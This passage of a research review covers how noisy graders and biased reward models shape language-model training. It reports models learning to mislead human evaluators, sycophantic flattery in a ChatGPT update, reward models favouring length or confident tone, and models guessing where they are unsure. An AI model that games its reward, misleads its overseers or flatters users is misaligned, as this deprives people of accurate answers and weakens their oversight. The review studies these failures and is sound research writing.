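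Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for a Llama model. Gupta and Joshi report that when the paper gave the models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory and Llama 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) pursues this explanation by looking for the point inside the model where it switches to memorised answers.

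Neither account seems to cover everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probability. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that told it to solve a mathematics problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the prompts nor the rewards could have taught the model any mathematics, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed.

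A rise in test scores is weak evidence that a reward was informative, so some researchers now train a second copy of the model on random rewards for comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports such a comparison. Training on real rewards cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while the copy trained on random rewards barely changed.

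### How much noise training can tolerate

Some researchers report that models learn well from very noisy grades, while others find that modest errors do lasting damage. The two groups mostly tested different kinds of error.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarding each program for the share of three tests it passed. One set of runs reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of programs. With 20% of groups reversed, the model finished within one percentage point of the 0.890 it scored with no results reversed, and with 30% it finished about two points lower. It did much worse at 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one.

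Reversing every grade in a group is a fairly mild form of corruption. It flips the sign of every advantage, so if a fraction f of groups are reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one. Grading errors on single outputs can do more harm. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves them tied and does no harm, but wrongly failing one gives that correct output an advantage of −2.65. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 10% noise, the model's best score was 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.864 with single outputs reversed, compared with 0.900 with clean grades. Only two runs had single-output errors, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

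Their noise was also resampled each time a problem came up, so if the grader misjudged a problem in one pass through the data, it would probably judge it correctly in the next. A mistake in an answer key, by contrast, recurs in every pass.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied lasting mistakes of this kind in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They took the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used, which the model itself had generated, and removed the 16.4% that seemed correct on rechecking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower than a model trained on correct ones, and about the same as a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the requested format. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the model scored 1.5 points lower than with correct answers.

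Applying the formula for random noise to one question at a time helps explain the damage. When the key lists the model's most common mistake as the answer to a question, every correct answer fails and the mistake passes, so a + b exceeds 1 for that question. Training then pushes the model towards the mistake each time the question comes up, even if the key is right about most other questions.

Real datasets also contain lasting errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning English questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Many fuzzy tasks are probably closer to this case, since a reference answer written by a confused expert stays wrong every time the developer uses it.

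Results also depend on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. The Qwen result may overstate the benefit of training, because Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% before training in a different set-up. Much of the rise may have come from learning how to present answers.

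The penalty for moving away from the starting model also matters. Under this penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a good output by exp(J/τ), where τ is the penalty's strength. If the starting model succeeds 10% of the time and τ = 0.25, the ideal policy succeeds 86% of the time with an error-free grader (J = 1), but only 45% of the time with J = 0.5. More training won't close that gap. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty, which may partly explain why they found losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips, as Gupta and Joshi report. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out clipping and trained for a fixed time.

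A developer who knows the error rates can try to correct for the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the rate of false passes and b is the rate of false fails. The result equals the true reward on average. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails, several models trained with this correction, or with a simpler one that uses only b, did nearly as well as with clean rewards. But the correction magnifies random variation as 1 − a − b approaches zero, and it assumes that errors are random. Zhu and Kang found that the simpler correction didn't help with lasting mistakes in the answer key.

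Real judge models fit the theory less neatly than artificial noise does. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached only 0.704. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was at the start. On an even mix of good and bad outputs, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. That should be plenty if the errors are random, so the most likely explanation is that the judges' errors were not random.

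### Getting more from rare successes

The most direct remedy for sparse rewards is partial credit. Suppose a prompt has five requirements and the policy meets each one half the time, independently. About 3% of outputs meet all five. With pass/fail grading, all eight outputs in a group therefore get the same score 78% of the time. If the score is instead the share of requirements met, this happens in only about one group in 5,500.

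*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist and a judge model to check the answer against every item. In the paper's example, a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", and an answer that meets two of these three requirements earns a reward of 2/3. Training with these rewards improved the model by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check.

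Checklists can also reduce noise, because the judge's errors on separate items partly cancel. But they also give incomplete answers some reward. Dash and colleagues work out when a checklist is still better than a single overall verdict, assuming that only complete answers count. Suppose a judge is right about each of three items 90% of the time, with independent errors, and an answer meets two of them. Their result guarantees that the checklist gives a more accurate update only if the overall judge would wrongly pass that answer at least 48% of the time. For an answer that meets none of the items, the threshold is about 9%. Partial credit is therefore riskiest for answers that are nearly right but miss something essential.

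Training also needs attempts that differ in quality. In the trial where 12 language models tried to reproduce a debate experiment, the earliest attempts were too poor to provide this variation. Later models wrote mostly correct code with subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign that made two opponents cooperate. Partial credit could separate those attempts from worse ones, but it might penalize the missing minus sign too lightly.

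When attempts are too poor to grade, the developer can start with an easier task. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the share of groups of eight attempts that all tie from 92% to 43%. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) first trained a model to check solutions to programming problems and then to write them, which gave the second stage a higher starting point. It also softened a rule that gave correct solutions no reward if they exceeded a length limit, by drawing the limit at random so that a slightly long solution would sometimes earn the reward. If the limit were drawn evenly from between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, a correct solution of 9,000 tokens would earn the reward 75% of the time.

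Developers can also choose prompts that the policy passes about half the time. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that the policy learns most from these, though their experiments didn't test this. The selection needs regular updating because prompts become easier as the policy improves. It also depends on a good grader. If a judge wrongly passes 40% of bad answers, a prompt that the policy never answers correctly will have a 40% pass rate and look moderately difficult. On a fuzzy task, selecting for middling pass rates may therefore favor the prompts on which the grader is least reliable.

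Feedback on individual steps can help with both ties and credit assignment. If every proof in a group fails, one that goes wrong at step 30 may still be more useful than one that goes wrong at step 2. *Cliff* (2026) uses a judge to find the first mistake in an output and treats the part before it separately. A policy might exploit this by padding that part with safe but useless steps. The paper shows that, at the output lengths in its runs, a correct output still earns more in total than a wrong one if each token before the mistake gets less than about 30% of the credit that a token in a correct output gets. In its main experiments, tokens before the mistake get no credit.

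The model that grades the steps can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Agrawal and colleagues in which a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a step grader supplied the whole reward. Using the step grader only for groups in which every output had failed avoided this drop, because the answer key still set the reward for all other groups.

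## Why a reward model can fasten on the wrong features

Random grading mistakes mostly slow training down, but a grader that consistently favours an irrelevant feature, such as length, trains the policy to produce more of it. Reward models are prone to this fault because they learn from people's choices, which usually come without reasons. If someone picks an answer that is more accurate, longer and more confident than the alternative, the training data may not show which difference mattered.

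### How developers fit a reward model

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains. The reward model gives each output a score, and the formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first output:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [ exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ]

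If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers multiply the probabilities of all the choices people made, and adjust the reward model's parameters to make this product as large as possible.

Only the gap between two outputs' scores matters, and training compares outputs for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for that prompt is harmless. A more serious problem is that many different reward functions can explain the same choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that more data doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity, and that an irrelevant feature can look just like a relevant one.

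### A worked example

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs, the more accurate answer is also longer, and raters choose it 81 times. In the other 10, the longer answer is less accurate, and raters choose it 6 times. In each pair, the reward model adds a weight w_L to the longer answer's score and a weight w_A to the more accurate answer's score.

In the 90 pairs, one answer leads by w_L + w_A. The formula fits best when its probability equals the observed 90%, and in the other 10 pairs when it equals the observed 60%. This gives two equations:

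w_L + w_A = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

w_L − w_A = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The fitted weights are about 1.30 for length and 0.90 for accuracy. Because length has the larger weight, the reward model always scores the longer answer higher, and it agrees with the raters on 81 + 6 = 87 of the 100 pairs. A rule based only on accuracy would agree on 81 + 4 = 85, so a developer comparing the two by their agreement with raters would see little difference and slightly prefer the model that favours length. A rule based only on length would also agree on 87, so the developer couldn't tell from this test whether the reward model uses accuracy.

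The fault matters once the policy starts to learn from the reward. Padding an answer without making it more accurate can raise its reward by 1.30, more than fixing its mistakes would. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the padded version over the original by about 13. Agreement with raters also does not measure the size of the scores. As Lamparth and colleagues note, doubling every score leaves all the rankings the same but changes the ideal policy just as halving τ would.

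The split between the two weights depends on the ten pairs in which the longer answer was the less accurate one. If two of the raters who chose the longer answer in those pairs had chosen the accurate one, the weights would have swapped. Without those pairs, length and accuracy would be confounded: the data would determine only the sum of their weights, and 2.20 for length and zero for accuracy would fit exactly as well as the reverse. Adding a thousand more pairs in which the longer answer was also the more accurate one would not help separate the two weights.

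More conflicting pairs would give better estimates of the weights, but they wouldn't necessarily increase the weight on accuracy. The raters in the example may prefer longer answers, or they may fail to notice mistakes in them. A reward model that fit their ratings perfectly would reproduce their bias towards length.

### Robots that learned the wrong goal

Early evidence came from simulated robots, where researchers know the true reward and can measure how much a faulty learned reward harms behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons of robot behaviour for each of three tasks, then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons and trained a robot on it. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well but mostly led to poor behaviour.

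| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards usually also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favour moving backwards, and the trained robot carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. On all three tasks, the learned reward gave this kind of failed behaviour a higher score than the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was at fault.

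A reward model could predict new comparisons accurately and still produce bad behaviour, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training comparisons. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the choices, one reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Missing information also caused failures. In a version of the feeding task where the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%.

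Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the robot's joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. This remedy is hard to apply to language because a reward model has to read the whole answer to judge its content, which also gives it access to the answer's length, layout and tone.

### Length, layout and confidence

People's choices between chatbot answers reflect these features as well as quality. Length played a part in many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues read, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also considers extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks. Some of these effects can be separated in real data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated how 24 features affected 15,000 human choices. Most of the estimates were only weakly correlated with one another, but a few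 were so strongly correlated that their individual sizes may be unreliable.

Confidence is a particular problem because it affects which errors raters notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Part of that correlation may arise because good answers sound more assertive, but the missed errors show that raters also gave confidence too much credit.

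Some current reward models have a related fault and mark answers down for being long. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four leading reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era. For each of many school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. The older reward model favoured the long correct answers. Several of the newer ones were more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the usual preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise found that standard reward models gave longer mathematics answers markedly lower scores.

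When the same researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the rate at which the reward models ranked the correct answer above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly, and the models favoured agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

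These tests measure the bias but don't show where it came from. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested one possible cause by adding a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better response. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on this data generally did worse on ordinary examples than the alternatives in the study, especially when the phrase was common. A confounded feature in the data can therefore be enough to mislead a reward model.

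### Why a penalty may move the problem

If a reward model favours long answers, a developer can subtract a small penalty from the reward for every token. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against one of the leading reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

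Their explanation is that pressure to be brief discourages hedging, and reward models already score unhedged answers higher. They ran four training runs at each penalty level on one small model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

Subtler corrections can fail in a similar way. One published method adjusts scores until they no longer depend on length. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But differences between answers to the same prompt drive training, and among such answers the four leading reward models now favoured shorter ones. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one.

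Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can always show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, the developer has to examine what the policy produces after training on the corrected reward, and measure features other than the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of such corrections, and none reported enough to do this. Even a thorough check can miss a bias that moved to a feature nobody thought to measure.

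### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that taught publicly deployed models an incidental feature. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward designed to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other outputs for the same problem.

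OpenAI wanted playful language, and a goblin metaphor is one way to be playful, so the reward probably scored outputs higher for a word that often accompanied that style. The audit doesn't fully separate the effect of the word from that of the style, because outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI doesn't say how it built the reward, so this may not be a case of a Bradley–Terry model going wrong.

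The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks it made the habit worse by reusing model outputs as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Unjustified confidence would be much harder to find and filter than a word like "goblin", which anyone can search for.

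### When evaluators are wrong about what happened

Sometimes a rater values the right thing but mistakenly believes that the output has it. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as feedback on what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval would then teach the system that people value grasping the ball.

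In their theory, every output contains some amount tₖ of each feature k, and the evaluator believes that it contains an amount bₖ. The evaluator's values are a set of unknown weights wₖ:

rating = Σ wₖbₖ  true value = Σ wₖtₖ

A developer who knows what the evaluator believed about each output can use the ratings to work out how much weight the evaluator gives each feature, then apply those weights to the features the outputs actually have. The true value of a possible output remains ambiguous if some change to the weights would alter it without changing any of the ratings.

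Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who rates four programs for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program has a security vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. Because the evaluator believes no program has a vulnerability, the weight on vulnerabilities is multiplied by zero in every rating. The ratings are therefore compatible with any weight, including one that rewards vulnerabilities.

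The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator also rates a program whose vulnerability they do notice. Suppose they rate this program −3 and the program with the hidden vulnerability 2, and both programs are valid and otherwise unremarkable. The developer can infer that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, so the program rated 2 is really worth −3. If the developer wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed both vulnerabilities, the programs would look identical but have different ratings. A least-squares fit would then average the vulnerabilities' apparent effects, 0 and −5, and give vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5, half the true size.

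More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator can make mistakes, as long as their beliefs vary enough across outputs to separate the features that matter. When they don't, prior knowledge of the evaluator's values can sometimes resolve the ambiguity.

This result is theoretical and rests on a demanding assumption, that the developer knows both what each output contains and what the evaluator believed about it. Lang and Forré show that a more general belief model can also work if it is rich enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models but haven't tested this. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, a developer may be no better than the evaluator at telling what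 an output contains.

### Asking for better feedback

The most direct way to test for a suspected bias towards some feature is to compare outputs that differ only in that feature. In the worked example, the fitted model predicts that raters would choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 79% of the time. Raters who cared only about accuracy would choose it about half the time, so 100 such pairs would easily reveal the difference. If raters do prefer the longer answer, training on their choices would reinforce the bias, so the developer would have to overrule them, for example by labelling the pairs as ties.

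Fein and colleagues used similar pairs to correct reward models without retraining them. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between long and short correct answers, then removed the part of the activity that lay in the direction of that difference. In a test on mathematics problems, each reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers. The correction almost eliminated the link between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, and the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method worked less well for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

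It is also hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. When Hosking and colleagues told models to answer cautiously, the share of answers that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Developers can test only the features they think of, so they can miss unexpected ones.

When features tend to occur together, it is more efficient to look for pairs in which they conflict. In the worked example, only conflicting pairs show whether length or accuracy has the larger weight, so 100 of them would be as informative on this question as 1,000 pairs from the original mixture. The trained policy can help find such pairs. For example, a single comparison between a robot that feeds the patient and one that holds the spoon behind the patient's head would have contradicted the reward that Tien and colleagues' robot had learned. They recommend collecting new comparisons during training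 for this reason, though they explored the idea only briefly. Even conflicting pairs can't correct for raters who consistently favour the wrong answer.

A developer could also ask raters why they chose an answer. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asked a simulated user which of two examples it preferred, which features mattered and which example was better on each feature. This produced more accurate rewards from fewer examples than the comparison methods, especially when only one of six features mattered. The simulated user always reported the reasons for its choices correctly. Human raters may not, and one who trusts an answer because it sounds confident will probably say they chose it for its accuracy.

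Having a language model guess raters' reasons is cheaper but less informative. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) does this by showing GPT-4o the two responses and the rater's choice. If the chosen answer is both longer and more accurate, GPT-4o has no more evidence about the rater's reason than the reward model had.

If raters score accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately, the developer can decide how much each one should count. In the worked example, the developer could give length no weight. But raters find it difficult to judge each quality independently. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses written for a different prompt. The raters correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect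 that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence every other judgement. Clearer instructions and better training might reduce this effect, but a rater who can't recognise a factual error will still give the wrong accuracy score.

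## Why training can favour answers that only look right

A rater who can't recognise a factual error will sometimes approve an answer that contains one. Training on that rater's approval removes the errors the rater notices, because they lower the reward, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the rater misses. If answers with these hidden errors earn more approval than correct answers, training also makes the errors more frequent.

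A policy can learn to give misleading answers without intending to deceive. It may first produce one by chance, and the update then makes that answer more likely because it earned a high reward. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect this problem even from AI systems that have no hidden goals. They argue that when such systems do research, the mistakes will cluster among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, but training on human feedback probably pushes AI systems harder in that direction.

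### A worked example

Suppose a model answers difficult questions. Before training, 50% of its answers are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but plausible. Graders accept 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the plausible wrong ones. They accept correct answers slightly less often than plausible wrong ones because the truth about a difficult question can be surprising or need many qualifications.

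Take the acceptance rate as the reward and apply the earlier formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results. With τ = 0.1, the three kinds of answer get these weights:

correct: 0.50 × exp(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 1,490

plainly wrong: 0.45 × exp(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 1.2

plausible but wrong: 0.05 × exp(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 405

Correct answers account for 1,490 of a total of about 1,897, or 79%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of τ, where a smaller τ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

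| τ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Plausible but wrong | Share that graders accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 49% |
| 1 | 64% | 29% | 7% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 79% | under 0.1% | 21% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 58% | about 0% | 42% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 6% | about 0% | 94% | 89% |

Optimising the same reward first raises accuracy and then lowers it. As τ falls, the ideal policy raises the probability of every answer whose reward is above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of the rest. The average starts at 0.49, so correct answers and plausible wrong ones both become more likely, while plainly wrong ones become less likely. Since correct answers are ten times as common as plausible wrong ones, accuracy rises. It peaks at about 84%, when the average reward reaches 0.8. After that, correct answers score below average and become less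 likely, and only plausible wrong ones become more likely.

The share of answers that graders accept rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

Checking the graders before training wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On the starting model's outputs, they pass 18% of wrong answers and fail 20% of correct ones. These error rates add up to far less than 100%, so training would keep improving the policy if they stayed fixed. But as the policy stops making the plain mistakes that the graders are good at catching, the same graders pass a larger share of the wrong answers that remain, 79% at τ = 0.2 and 90% at τ = 0.1.

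The harm occurs only when wrong answers outscore correct ones. If graders accepted 90% of both correct and plausible wrong answers, their ratio would stay at ten to one and accuracy would level off at 91%. If graders accepted 95% of the correct answers but still 90% of the plausible wrong ones, accuracy would keep rising towards 100%. Making plausible wrong answers rarer at the start only delays the harm. If they started at 0.1% instead of 5%, with plainly wrong answers making up the difference, accuracy would be 77% at τ = 0.02 but only 2% at τ = 0.01.

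### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people's judgements. It used two tasks with known answers, which showed when evaluators were wrong. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average.

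For the questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models, one built from general preferences between chatbot answers and one from human judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience then judged outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Nobody knew which model had produced an output.

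| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column alone would not show this, because evaluators can approve a larger share of wrong outputs even while a policy improves, as they do near the top of the worked example. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

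Judging by the evaluators' comments, before training the model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but usually failed the student's first test.

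Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious faults in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. Training had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the policy usually couldn't have found the right answer. When they reran the training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

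They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. Cutting the passage again lowered accuracy a good deal but didn't bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the other changes must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings.

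The original researchers replied that many developers shorten inputs, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback misleads people by default, but better evidence about the narrower case where the policy can't find the right answer and the grader can't check it. Training then mainly rewards persuasion. Some fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise may resemble this case.

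### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A commercial system provided a clearer example. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

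The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time. Someone who enjoys hearing that a rash plan is brilliant may regret it a month later. Such users understand the answer when they rate it but can't yet see its effects.

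*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't detect the problem before release, though some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI launched the update anyway because it did well in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions. Like the new reward, those tests relied on users' immediate reactions, so they were likely to miss the same problems. The testers' unease was more independent evidence and deserved more weight.

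### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training can favour misleading answers even when the grader never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines why models confidently state falsehoods, or hallucinate. It argues that these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text but can't distinguish some false statements from true ones. It argues that they persist because developers later optimise models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

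Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Any chance of being right, however small, makes guessing the better strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. The grader in such a test marks every answer accurately, but it gives a confident wrong answer the same score as an admission of ignorance.

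Rewards based on preferences can have a similar effect, since reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters tend to do the same.

Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how existing tests award points. They doubt that adding separate tests for hallucination would help, because developers compete on the established ones. One possible change is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

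p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

points for answering and zero for abstaining. The two are equal when p = t, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% likely to be right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain, while one that is 90% likely to be right expects +0.6.

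The same rule can serve as a training reward. The policy doesn't have to estimate its chance of success first. If it samples both answers and abstentions for a question that it usually gets wrong, the abstentions get a higher reward on average, and the update makes them more likely. A harsh penalty could backfire early in training, though. If the policy learns to abstain on everything difficult, whole groups of outputs will tie at zero and provide no training signal.

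Models differ widely in how readily they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all, among those it doesn't answer fully correctly. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* gives a rate of about 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Capable models therefore don't inevitably guess often, although these figures don't show which training choices account for the difference.

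### Rewarding accurate confidence

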